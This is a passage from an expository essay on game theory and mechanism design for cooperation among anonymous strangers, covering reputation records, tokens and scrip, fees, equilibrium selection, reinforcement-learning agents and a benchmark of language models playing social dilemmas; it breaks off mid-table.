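However, a player with an odd number of defections would gain by forging another. The working paper finds that when records count defections, only plans with a permanent limit are both safe from such forgery and meet the requirement that partners never settle for a worse outcome.

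Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, analyze the most basic plan with a limit, in which two partners cooperate if both have fewer than a set number of recorded defections and otherwise both defect. Mistakes soon exclude almost everyone if the limit is too low, but newcomers can cheat without punishment until they get close to the limit if it is too high.

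This plan works only if G < L/(1 + L). Even then, when players stay for a long time and mistakes are rare, the share of cooperators can be at most L/(1 + L), or about 71% if L = 2.5.

The ceiling comes from players who are one defection short of the limit. When they meet an excluded player, they are supposed to defect and so become excluded themselves. If a share c of the population still has good records, a player who cooperated instead would keep their good record and could expect about c/(1 − c) more rounds of cooperation before meeting the next excluded player. If those rounds were worth more than L, the player would give up L to cooperate with the excluded player, and the punishment would fail. Letting cooperation repair a player's record does not raise the ceiling.

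### Adding context

Punishing others no longer conflicts with keeping a good record if records also show what each partner did. Players can then treat defecting against a cooperator as an offence and defecting against a defector as harmless. Clark and colleagues show that these records are enough to sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. In one of their plans, players with good records cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. Players with bad records defect until they have completed a set number of mutual defections, and then regain their good standing.

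Airbnb provides some of this context, because users can read the feedback that a prospective partner left for other people. But context may be harder to collect honestly. People who report only what a partner did have no reason to lie, since the report doesn't affect their own record, but they do if the report helps to justify their own conduct. Wolitzky also describes evidence that eBay users were right to fear retaliation for negative comments. In 2008, eBay switched to a system that rated only sellers.

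Players don't need context if they can refuse to deal with someone. Suppose refusing is worse for both partners than mutual cooperation but better than being cheated. Then nobody is tempted to refuse a partner who will cooperate, so records can ignore refusals and count only defections. Researchers disagree about whether human cooperation depends on punishing cheaters or just on avoiding them, and this result supports the view that avoiding them can be enough.

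Leaving details out of a record can also help. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see a borrower's last T rounds. If a borrower's only default was exactly T rounds ago, their record is about to be clean, so lenders have no reason to refuse them now. That makes the oldest round useless, and the same reasoning then applies to the next oldest, until lending breaks down. Lending can survive if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in the last T rounds.

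### Seeing a few past actions

Even without formal records, Ann might hear about a few things Ben has done. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models this by showing each player a small random sample of the partner's past actions. It also assumes that a few players are committed to fixed strategies.

The outcome again depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator (G > L) or a defector. Because some people are committed, a player whose sample includes more defections is more likely to defect now. If G > L, defecting gains most against people who seem likely to cooperate, so players would defect against partners whose samples show few defections and cooperate more with those whose samples show many. Someone who always defects then gains in every round and is treated at least as well as anyone else, so cooperation collapses however many actions players can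 see. This proof assumes that players respond only to the sample. Without that restriction, Heller and Mohlin rule out full cooperation but not partial cooperation.

If G < L and players see at least two actions, cooperation is possible. Players cooperate if they see no defections, defect if they see two or more, and defect with some probability q if they see exactly one. If they always forgave a single defection, someone who cheated occasionally would almost never be punished, but if they always punished it, each defection would cause several more, because it appears in several later samples.

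To find q, let k be the number of actions in a sample and p the chance that a partner with one observed defection will defect now. Defecting against this partner gains pL + (1 − p)G. On average, k later partners will see this defection, and each will respond with probability q by defecting, which costs 1 + L. Players are willing to choose at random when the gain and the cost are equal:

q = [pL + (1 − p)G] / [k(1 + L)].

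With G = 1, L = 3 and k = 2, q is between 1/8 and 3/8, depending on p.

Heller and Mohlin also compare other kinds of information:

| What players see about a partner's past | When full cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| One action | G < L and G ≤ 1 |
| Two or more actions | G < L |
| Two or more outcomes, showing both players' actions | G < (1 + L)/2 |
| Two or more outcomes, showing only whether there was a conflict | G < (1 + L)/2 |
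| Only actions toward partners who cooperated | Always |

When players see only conflicts, a defection damages the reputations of both the cheater and the victim. To deter cheating, each defection must lead to at least G/(1 + L) later defections against the cheater on average, and the victim suffers just as many. If G is greater than (1 + L)/2, each defection therefore causes more than one other, and conflicts multiply.

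A record that shows only how someone treated cooperators supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, because punishing a defector is not recorded. It reveals less than a full history but lets others tell cheating from punishment, which a full history does not reliably allow when some people are committed to fixed behavior.

### How a token replaces memory

Suppose players take turns needing help and being able to give it, and help others only in exchange for a token. A player who refuses to help has no token to offer when they next need help. Their partner doesn't have to know who they are, or even that they refused anyone.

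*Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) shows when this is an equilibrium. In one version of the game, helping lowers the helper's payoff from 8 to 2 and raises the recipient's from 8 to 20. A player gives up 6 now to gain 12 in the next round, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/2.

The players could also do without tokens by threatening to stop helping altogether after anyone refuses. This requires the same patience, but it works only if everybody learns of the refusal and expects the others to carry out the threat. With tokens, players only need to check whether a partner has one. In theory, then, tokens don't make more cooperation possible in this game, but they could make it easier for strangers to coordinate.

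Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and Trust among Strangers*, tested this with 448 students at Purdue University. The students played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 32, with the payoffs above and randomly assigned roles. In groups larger than two, they changed partners at random and couldn't recognise one another. After each round, all students learned how many people in their group had helped. Half the sessions included worthless tokens that nobody had to use or accept.

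Without tokens, students helped 70.7% of the time in pairs, 49.1% in groups of four, and even less often in larger groups. With tokens, the rate stayed about the same as groups grew. When the person in need had a token, 50.4% of potential helpers helped in exchange for it, 44.0% refused, and hardly anyone helped for free.

Tokens largely replaced unconditional help. In the sessions without tokens, 45.6% of potential helpers gave it. In the sessions with tokens, only 13.9% helped when the other person had none to offer. Tokens made cooperation more reliable in large groups, but people who had none fared much worse than they would have in a group without tokens.

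Camera and Casari (2012), in *The coordination value of monetary exchange*, also found that tokens promoted help among strangers. Records did less well in a related experiment that Bigoni and colleagues review. In groups of four, cooperation was 48.2% without monitoring, 37.5% when helpers could pay to see what the person in need had done before, and 49.4% when the person in need could pay to publish the helper's choice. Free and automatic records might have worked better. In another experiment with groups of four, cooperation was 81.5% when players knew whom they were meeting and what that person had done, compared with about 59% when they didn't.

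### How much money a community needs

Online communities can use an artificial currency, called scrip, in the same way. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) begins with the story of a babysitting cooperative on Capitol Hill whose members paid each other in coupons. At first there were too few coupons, so couples saved them and stayed at home, which left nobody to babysit for. After the cooperative issued more, couples went out more, but eventually it issued so many that hardly anyone wanted to babysit.

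In one scrip model, one randomly selected user at a time wants a service and pays one unit of scrip to a volunteer who can provide it. If users are patient and numerous, there is an equilibrium in which each user volunteers only while holding less scrip than some threshold. Requests then fail mainly when the requester has no scrip.

Suppose all users are alike and stop working once they have 9 units of money. If they hold 2 units on average, about 31% of them have none, but if they hold 4.5 on average, only 10% have none. More money therefore helps at first. But it also makes users less eager to earn, so the amount at which they stop working falls. Above a critical money supply, the only equilibrium of this kind is for nobody to work.

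The best supply is just below this point, so a small miscalculation can shut the system down. Kash and colleagues suggest adjusting the price of a service instead of the money supply, since doubling the price has the same effect as halving everybody's money. Prices that move freely should prevent a crash, but they bring speculation and extra costs for users.

Users who don't behave as the model assumes also change how much money the system needs:

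- **Hoarders** take money out of circulation, so other users run out more often. They can also prevent a crash, because they always want to earn more.
- **Altruists** help for free, which has the same effect as adding money. They make everyone better off until there are so many that others stop working.
- **People who pool their money** run out less often and don't need to work as much, which leaves more work for others. Kash and colleagues conclude that a way to borrow scrip could help everybody, if the designer can prevent abuse.

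If every new user receives free scrip, anyone can open extra accounts to collect it. Newcomers should therefore start with no scrip, which also removes any reason to leave and rejoin. Extra identities would still help a user get work, because they raise the chance that the system will pick that user from among the volunteers. The first few help most, so even a moderate cost per identity should keep their number small. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) finds that if many people use extra identities, those who don't will typically do poorly.

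### Rewarding contributors with better service

File-sharing networks show why a designer might want such a system. A study in 2000 found that almost 70% of Gnutella users shared no files. When Daniel Hughes, Geoff Coulson and James Walkerdine repeated the study in 2005, the figure had risen to about 85%. The network kept running because a small minority supplied most of the files.

That generosity can undermine a scrip system. Kash and colleagues consider a network where each user can meet 1% of requests, makes one request a day, and gains ten times as much from receiving a file as they lose by providing one. With about 1,150 altruists, free help is nearly always available, so no one else has a reason to work for scrip.

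BitTorrent, another file-sharing system, rewards contributors directly. Each user's program uploads mainly to the people who are currently sending it the most data. It also uploads to a few others at random, so newcomers can get started. This method needs no names or lasting records, because both sides contribute at the same time. Free riders can still collect the random uploads by connecting to many people.

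Direct exchange is less suitable for Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers, called relays. Relay operators aren't supposed to know whose traffic they carry, so they can't favor users who have carried theirs. In *Building Incentives into Tor* (2010), Tsuen-Wan Ngan, Roger Dingledine and Dan Wallach proposed that the servers that list Tor's relays should also measure the relays' performance and give the good ones a "gold star". Other relays would then forward the traffic of gold-star operators first. In simulations, people who ran relays sometimes got twice the throughput of those who didn't.

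The reward weakens anonymity. Only people who run gold-star relays can send fast traffic, and they are a much smaller group than all Tor users. An observer who can tell that several visits to a website came from the same person can narrow the group further by checking which relays had a star each time. Suppose 2,000 relays qualify, and each has its star 90% of the time, independently of the others. After 50 visits, only about ten other relays would have had a star every time.

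In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cooperation in Anonymity Networks* (2012), Mu Yang, Vladimiro Sassone and Sardaouna Hamadou analyzed the burden of cooperation and the gold-star scheme in an older anonymity system called Crowds. In their model, users can differ in how they weigh the burdens and benefits of cooperating. This matters because the people who most need anonymity may not want a reward that makes them easier to identify.

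One way to hide who contributes is to give everyone some priority. BRAIDS, which Rob Jansen, Nicholas Hopper and Yongdae Kim proposed in 2010, gives all users a few free tickets for faster service and lets relays earn more. Because every user has tickets and blind signatures hide who spends each one, fast traffic need not come from a relay operator.

Tor has adopted neither scheme and still relies on volunteers, whom it does not reward with payment or faster service. Nym, a newer anonymity network, pays the people who run its nodes in a cryptocurrency token. Paying them in tokens leaves their own traffic unmarked, but the network still has to check that each node does its work.

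## When does changing the rules beat finding the best outcome under them?

Fees, permanent names, records and tokens can increase cooperation, but somebody has to run them, and they can cost money or reduce privacy. Whether they are worth it depends on how good an outcome people could reach without them.

### Two maximization problems

Let W(G) be the highest welfare that any stable outcome of a game G gives its players. Berker and Conitzer look for an outcome that reaches it, within the fixed sequences they consider. A designer can instead choose a change c, which turns G into a new game G_c at a cost K(c). The designer's problem is to

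maximize W(G_c) − K(c) over the available changes.

W(G_c) is a maximum over stable outcomes, so the designer has to find the best stable outcome again for each changed game. A change is worth making if W(G_c) − K(c) is greater than W(G). Using people's current behavior as the baseline instead of W(G) could credit the new rules with gains that people could have made under the old ones.

W(G) also shows how much there is to gain. If W* is welfare when everyone who is free to cooperate does so, better incentives can add at most W* − W(G). Results from earlier sections give very different values for this gap, measured here per player and round:

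| Setting | Best stable outcome | Full cooperation | Most that new rules can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 randomly matched strangers, about 10% of whom always defect | 0.084 at most | 0.8 | 0.72 to 0.8 |
| Public records with free names, 10% of players replaced each round | 0.947 | 1 | 0.053 |
| Three-action restart game, very patient players, 2% of relationships ending by accident each round | 7.86 | 8 | 0.14 |

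Changing the rules helps most when strangers switch partners every round, because they can achieve almost none of their potential cooperation under the existing rules. Patient partners who can stay together already achieve most of it without new rules.

The two problems also have the same mathematical form. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) introduce a mediator who commits to a strategy, such as a way to advise players or allocate goods in an auction. They look for the strategy that maximizes an objective while ensuring that no player can gain by deviating. Depending on the mediator's powers, the solution is the best equilibrium of a given game or the best design for a new one. They find it by setting up a contest in which one side proposes a strategy for the mediator and the other searches for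 a profitable deviation.

### Adding a fee to the restart game

A fee in the three-action game shows what changing the rules can add. The calculation below extends the stability condition in Berker and Conitzer's paper, but is not in the paper itself.

Suppose a platform charges each player F for every new match. A cheater then has to pay F again as well as repeat the hazing. For very patient players, a plan is stable if, before each action,

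F + accumulated hazing > the action's threshold.

The thresholds are −8 for D, 3 for C1 and 6 for C2. Each round of D requires 4 in hazing, and each round of C1 requires 3.

| Fee | Best opening before permanent C2 | Hazing | Fee plus hazing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, C1 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | D, C1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | D, C1 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | D | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | C1 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | C1 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | C1 | 3 | 9 |
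| 7 | None | 0 | 7 |

The total has to exceed 6, so with whole-number fees it is at least 7. A fee of 1 or 2 doesn't shorten the hazing, so the designer has to find the best plan again for each fee.

If the platform keeps the fee, players gain almost nothing by paying it instead of going through a hazing period. At δ = 0.9, a fee of 6/0.9, or about 6.67, lets them cooperate from the first round, while the best hazing period lowers their payoff by 6.7.

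The main advantage of a fee over hazing is that the platform can give the money back. If 2% of relationships end by accident each round, a fee of 7 costs each player 0.14 per round on average. Sharing the revenue equally among all players returns the same amount, so the average payoff rises from 7.86 to 8. In a large population this hardly weakens the deterrent, since a cheater gets back only a tiny part of their own fee. The payoff lost to hazing can't be returned, because the cooperation that would have produced it never took place.

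New partners also can't agree to skip a fee that the platform collects, as they could skip hazing, unless they can meet somewhere else.

A fee per match deters cheating only if honest players pay it less often than cheaters do. Under random matching, everyone pays every round, so cheaters pay no more than honest players.

### When a partner makes a mistake

Suppose Ann plays D by accident when both partners should play C2, and they separate. Ann gets 14 instead of 8 in that round but loses 7 by starting again, so she ends up only 1 worse off. Ben gets 0 instead of 8 and also loses 7 by starting again, so he ends up 15 worse off.

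These losses are the same whether starting again means hazing or a fee of 7. Returning the fees helps players on average, but it doesn't compensate Ben in particular. The platform could charge only Ann, but somebody would have to decide who broke the plan, as with a bond. Friedman and Resnick note that people on the internet often distrust central authorities.

With a higher fee, partners could forgive some mistakes. If they separated after only half of all defections, as decided by a coin toss that both could see, a fee of just over 12 would still deter cheating. The platform could return this larger fee too, whereas it could not return what partners lose through extra hazing. But Ann and Ben would both save the fee by staying together whatever the coin showed, and if people expected this, the fee would no longer deter cheating.

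With the opening D, C1, the partner of a player committed to defecting finds out in the second round, having earned 4 in total instead of 16, a loss of 12. With a fee of 7 and no hazing, the partner finds out in the first round but loses 8 and also pays the fee, for a total loss of 15. If the platform returns the fees, the average loss is only 8. The defectors pay the fee in every round, and most of that money goes to other people.

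### What a designer must control and know

Charging for matches requires control over how people meet, but someone without that control may still be able to promise rewards. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) ask how much a trustworthy outsider would have to pay to make a chosen outcome the only rational one, if the outsider can see what everyone does but can't forbid or fine anything.

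An outsider can sometimes steer users' choices by promising payments it never has to make. Suppose two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user gets 6 from the fast one and 4 from the slow one when using it alone, but half as much when both choose the same one. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other user does, the first user now does best with the fast provider and the second with the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider owes neither payment.

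In general, the price is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone from the chosen outcome. It is zero exactly when the outcome is already an equilibrium. In a single round of the three-action game, each player gains 6 by deviating from mutual C2, so the outsider would have to pay 12 per pair. Without the threat of separation, the outsider would have to pay this every round. The platform's fee is much smaller because the prospect of continued cooperation provides most of the incentive not to deviate. The platform also only needs to see when a new match begins, not what anyone does.

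Changing the rules and finding the best outcome under them require different knowledge of payoffs. Choosing the best hazing period requires knowing the matched payoff and the best deviation payoff for every action. Underestimating the best deviation payoff against C2 by just 1 would make the opening D, C1 unstable. Players could add another round of C1 to be safe, but they would lose 3 more in every new relationship. A platform could instead raise the fee by 3 and refund it, though higher fees may exclude poorer people.

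A designer may also be able to learn about payoffs by experimenting. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies learning programs that, over time, do about as well as if they had always played the best single action. A designer can pay these programs for particular actions and infer their preferences by searching for the payments that exactly offset the differences in payoff between actions. The number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of action combinations.

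This method reveals how a player ranks their own actions for given choices by the others. It can't show how much the player benefits from what others do, because that doesn't affect the player's choices within a round. In the three-action game, it would show that D earns 6 more than C2 against a partner who plays C2, which the platform needs to know to set the fee. It wouldn't show that mutual C2 is worth 4 more than mutual D, a difference that determines the hazing cost of D and is the reason for wanting cooperation.

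New rules can also affect who gets the benefits. In an example from *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), two players promise to pay each other for cooperating. These promises make cooperation the only equilibrium, but one player ends up with less than 6, compared with 7 if both had cooperated without payments. That is still more than the 3 this player gets when neither cooperates.

### One good equilibrium or only good ones

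The comparison so far assumes that people reach the best equilibrium. But in the three-action game, playing D forever is stable at any fee.

Computer scientists measure this risk with two ratios. The price of stability is the best possible payoff divided by the payoff in the best equilibrium, and the price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium instead. In the three-action game, very patient players can average 8 over the long run in the best equilibrium and 4 in the worst. The best possible average is also 8, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2. The fee removes the hazing but changes neither ratio.

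The gap can be much larger. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, gives an example in which k users can share a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1 and nobody gains by switching to the cheap link alone, so the price of anarchy is k. The price of stability in such cost-sharing games is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or about 2.9 for ten users. The paper considers the price of stability the relevant measure when a protocol can propose a solution that each user then accepts or rejects. Without such a protocol, the price of anarchy is more informative.

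Economists make a similar distinction between partial implementation, in which a good outcome is one of the equilibria, and full implementation, in which every equilibrium is good. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) illustrates the difference with a planner who asks at least three people to describe the state of the world and ignores a lone dissenter. Nobody can change the result alone, so everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is everyone telling the same lie.

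Guaranteeing a good outcome can be harder than making one possible. *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who knows the whole game and has a fixed budget for subsidies. For one class of goals, deciding whether some subsidy can make the goal hold in at least one equilibrium is NP-complete. Requiring it to hold in every equilibrium puts the problem in a class that most experts believe is harder. For a broader class of goals, though, the two versions are equally hard. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) justifies the stricter requirement on the grounds that a system with one good equilibrium can still get stuck in a bad one.

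Monderer and Tennenholtz's payments would provide this guarantee in the three-action game. A player who chose C2 would receive 6 if the partner also played C2, slightly more than 11 if the partner played C1, and slightly more than 4 if the partner played D. C2 would then be the best choice in a single round whatever the partner did. With both players choosing C2, only the payments of 6 would be made, and a flat tax of 6 per player per round could fund them. But the scheme requires the power to tax and reliable information about every action, so it would suit few anonymous settings.

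### Agreeing on a plan

When several equilibria remain, players need a way to choose the same one. Zhang and colleagues argue in their paper on optimal equilibria that a convention of choosing the one with the highest welfare would reduce the risk of a mismatch. This is a reason to compute that equilibrium even if nobody can change the game.

The convention isn't always enough, because several plans may be equally good. Finding an exact optimum can also be hard, and two players who use different approximations could choose different openings and separate by mistake. Having someone compute one plan and announce it would be safer.

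An announcement can change behavior without threats or rewards. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler had people play a game in which each player wants the other to back down, but both do badly if neither does. When a third party's message highlighted one equilibrium, players tended to reach it, even when they could see that a random mechanical process had chosen the message. This is encouraging for plans that give partners unequal roles, although remembering who should back down is simpler than following a long sequence.

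A message recommending the better equilibrium may not be enough to get learning programs to play it. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which programs settle on the worse of two equilibria unless they start close to the better one. A mediator can steer them to the better one by paying a small reward for the desired action and compensating them when others deviate.

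No fixed total budget is enough for every length of play, but the average payment per round can shrink toward zero. In ordinary single-round games played T times, the average falls in proportion to T^(−1/4), so playing 10,000 times as long cuts it to a tenth, while the total grows a thousandfold. These results cover only a fixed group of players, not people who keep leaving for new partners.

The importance of shared expectations makes it harder to distinguish changing a game from choosing an equilibrium. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, point out that a law doesn't directly change anyone's payoff. Breaking it leaves someone worse off only because police, judges and other people respond, and they do so because they expect others to respect the law too. In a larger game that includes the enforcers, passing a law is a way of selecting an equilibrium.

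This argument is strong for bans and fines, which many people have to carry out. It is weaker for a platform whose software won't start a match until both players have paid, although the platform's owner still has to want to keep that rule. The distinction is most useful when the people choosing a plan can take the enforcers' behavior as given.

### Where each aim fits

Finding the best outcome under existing rules is the natural aim when nobody controls how people meet. For instance, the developers of trading bots on an open network might be unable to charge for matches, but they could publish a common opening sequence. This approach also suits long relationships. In the three-action game with 2% of relationships ending each round, a fee system that costs more than 0.14 per player per round to run would leave people worse off than hazing does.

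The case for new rules gets stronger as relationships get shorter. If 10% of relationships end each round, players lose about 0.67 per round to hazing. At 15%, the opening D, C1 no longer deters cheating, and with the best alternative, D, D, they lose about 1.11. New rules are also more attractive when payoffs are uncertain, because a returnable fee can include a safety margin that would be wasteful if it took the form of extra hazing.

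If the population is stuck in mutual defection, neither a fee nor a better plan will help unless people come to expect cooperation. In that case, an announcement is worth trying before paying anyone, because it is cheap and may be enough.

A designer can also combine the two approaches. If some people can afford a fee of 4 but not 7, the platform can charge 4 and let new partners play one round of C1 before they cooperate fully.

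## Do learning agents and language models cooperate with strangers?

An equilibrium shows what rational players could sustain, but real programs have to learn or guess how to play. Some researchers study how cooperation develops through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favor those that earn more. A common method is Q-learning. For each action in each situation, the program keeps an estimate, Q, of the total payoff it can expect. After acting, it updates the estimate:

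new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff received + γ × highest Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much the latest experience counts, and γ is a discount factor. The program mostly chooses actions with high estimates but sometimes tries others in case they are better.

### Learning whom to choose

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained groups of Q-learning agents on a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. In each round, every agent saw what all the others had done in their last game and then picked a partner, who couldn't refuse.

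When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents soon learned to defect and never recovered. Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first, because none had yet learned to pick good ones and a record of cooperation therefore brought no benefit. They then began to seek out recent cooperators to exploit them. This gave cooperators more games to play, and extra games could only help them, since no payoff was below 0. Next, agents learned to defect against partners who had just defected, which made exploitation less profitable. After about 15,000 training episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy.

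Tit-for-tat agents sometimes earned less than agents that always cooperated. When they punished a defector, their own last move became a defection, so other agents avoided them. Clark and colleagues identified the same problem in records that list only a player's own actions.

The result also depended on how often agents tried something new. Agents that experimented too little never reached cooperation, while agents that experimented too much got through the early stages faster but cooperated less in the end, because random defections kept disrupting good partnerships.

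### Learning when to leave

These agents could see everyone's last move, which is far more than an anonymous setting allows. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, gave agents less information and less choice. Twenty Q-learning agents played 20 rounds per episode. The payoff for cheating was 5, and the other payoffs were unchanged. Before each round, either partner could leave, and both then got a random new partner from those available.

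The agents again began by defecting, and they changed partners most of the time. Many then learned a rule called Out-for-Tat, which means staying with a partner who has just cooperated and leaving one who has just defected. Others learned to stay whatever happened. Cooperation became common only after these rules had spread, because they let cooperators who found each other stay together. After 100,000 episodes, nearly 80% of agents cooperated, and in longer runs cooperation levelled off at around 85%.

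Leung and Turrini explain that Out-for-Tat is easier to learn than tit-for-tat, because staying with a cooperator is always good and leaving a defector does no harm when a replacement is immediately available. When they forced every agent to follow Out-for-Tat, cooperation rose sooner but ended at a similar level.

However, new partners in this experiment were not complete strangers, because each agent saw its new partner's last move, even if that move had been against somebody else. A serial defector that met a tit-for-tat player would therefore get a payoff of 1 instead of 5. The threat of losing a partner and this one-move record both discouraged cheating, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

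In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell and colleagues studied agents that know nothing about a new partner. The agents learned to stay through the first few rounds whatever the partner did, and only then adopted rules like Out-for-Tat. This makes sense if relationships start with a period of mutual defection, because an agent that left at the first defection would never get past that period.

### Do victims leave?

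The restart model assumes that a player always leaves a partner who breaks the plan. Leung and Turrini's results only partly support this. By the end of training, nearly half of the agents combined Out-for-Tat with either tit-for-tat or constant cooperation, but many others never chose to leave. Victims who stay can still deter cheating if they retaliate or restart the sequence, but not if they keep cooperating. Late in training, agents that always defected made most of the decisions to leave, so some cheaters would have left even if their victims had wanted to stay.

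Whether a victim gains by leaving also depends on who else is available. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini placed 1,000 agents in a network with about 30 neighbors each. Each agent either cooperated with all its neighbors or defected against all of them. The hardest version used Friedman and Resnick's payoffs. The agents used Q-learning to learn when to cut a link. They chose whether to cooperate by sometimes copying a neighbor, and were more likely to do so if that neighbor had a higher total payoff.

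More than 90% of agents adopted Out-for-Tat early on. If they had enough chances to change links before copying one another, cooperation spread to nearly everyone. If they had few such chances, defection took over and some agents returned to a policy of never leaving, which was reasonable because a random replacement would probably have been another defector. Cooperation also spread more slowly when agents had more neighbors, because cooperators needed more time to cut their links to all the defectors around them.

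The assumption that victims leave is therefore plausible once most strangers follow a cooperative plan, as they do in the restart model's equilibrium, but less plausible in a population still stuck in mutual defection.

Leaving a partner can also help cheaters escape punishment. But in *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) found that average cooperation in evolutionary simulations was substantially higher when players could leave, partly because cooperators ended up with other cooperators.

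### Four dilemmas for language models

Researchers have to build a reinforcement learner for a particular game, but a language model can read the rules of almost any game and start playing. In *CoopEval*, Emanuel Tewolde, Xiao Zhang and colleagues used this flexibility to compare several ways of encouraging cooperation among the same agents. They told each model to maximize its own points, and described four social dilemmas without naming them:

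- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 3, and the victim gets 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each choose whether to keep 1 or pay it into a fund. The fund grows by half and is then split equally, so a player who pays in 1 gets back only 0.5 of it.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both charge 2.
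- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the money is invested and shared, and 4 if neither cooperates.

The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Stronger models have come out since.

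Without any help, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not it reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games but contributed to the public good only about 20% of the time.

The researchers then changed the rules in four ways. In the first, repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, above the 50% that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, reputation, players met new partners every round but could see what those partners had done in the last three rounds. The other two, mediation and contracts, can work even between strangers who meet once.

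### How mediators and contracts work

A mediator is a trusted third party that makes a player's move for them if they ask it to. Everyone knows its plan in advance. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player's own payoffs are then:

| Player's choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
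|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too. If the mediator cooperated even for a player who delegated alone, the partner could get a payoff of 3 by defecting, and nobody would have a reason to delegate.

A contract instead changes the payoffs by requiring players to pay one another. Suppose two players sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates collects 2 from the other:

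| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 |

If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. A player who defects gets 3 from the game but must pay 2. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 would work, since a player gains 1 by defecting. The contract takes effect only if both players sign, so a player risks nothing by signing first. Unlike the outsider's promises that Monderer and Tennenholtz studied, this contract needs no money from anyone else.

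Mediators and contracts remove the gain from cheating in the same round that the cheating happens, so they don't depend on later punishment. A serial defector who signed this contract with one stranger after another would get 1 each time instead of 3. Nobody would need to know the defector's past or expect to meet them again.

These arrangements still require trust in whoever runs them. The mediator has to know how many players have delegated and control their moves. Contracts require payoffs that one player can transfer to another, and a way to collect them. An anonymous agent might disappear without paying, so players would probably have to deposit the money before playing.

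### What the theory promises

Theorem 1 in *CoopEval* covers every game in which some combination of actions gives all players more than they get in a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation gives both players more than mutual defection. The theorem states that players can reach the better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts, and also under repetition or reputation if further rounds are likely enough.

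The proof adapts grim trigger to each mechanism. With contracts, the players agree in advance to sign only a contract that makes the better actions worthwhile, and defect if it is not adopted. With reputation, a player who fails to cooperate with someone who has a good label gets a bad one, and everybody then defects against that player.

To work out these labels, players need to know whom their partner met earlier, how those people had behaved, and so on. The theorem therefore applies only when reputations show these fuller histories without a time limit. If players see only their partner's own record, or only the last few rounds, the paper proves a weaker result, a Nash equilibrium in which players might not want to carry out their threats.

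The theorem shows that cooperation is possible under all these rules, but not that players will cooperate. Universal defection remains an equilibrium. A player gains nothing by being the only one to delegate or sign. But in the examples above, a player also loses nothing by doing so, whereas someone who cooperates first in a repeated game can lose if the partner defects. This may help explain why mediation and contracts worked better in the experiments.

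### How the mechanisms performed

The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
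| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not available |
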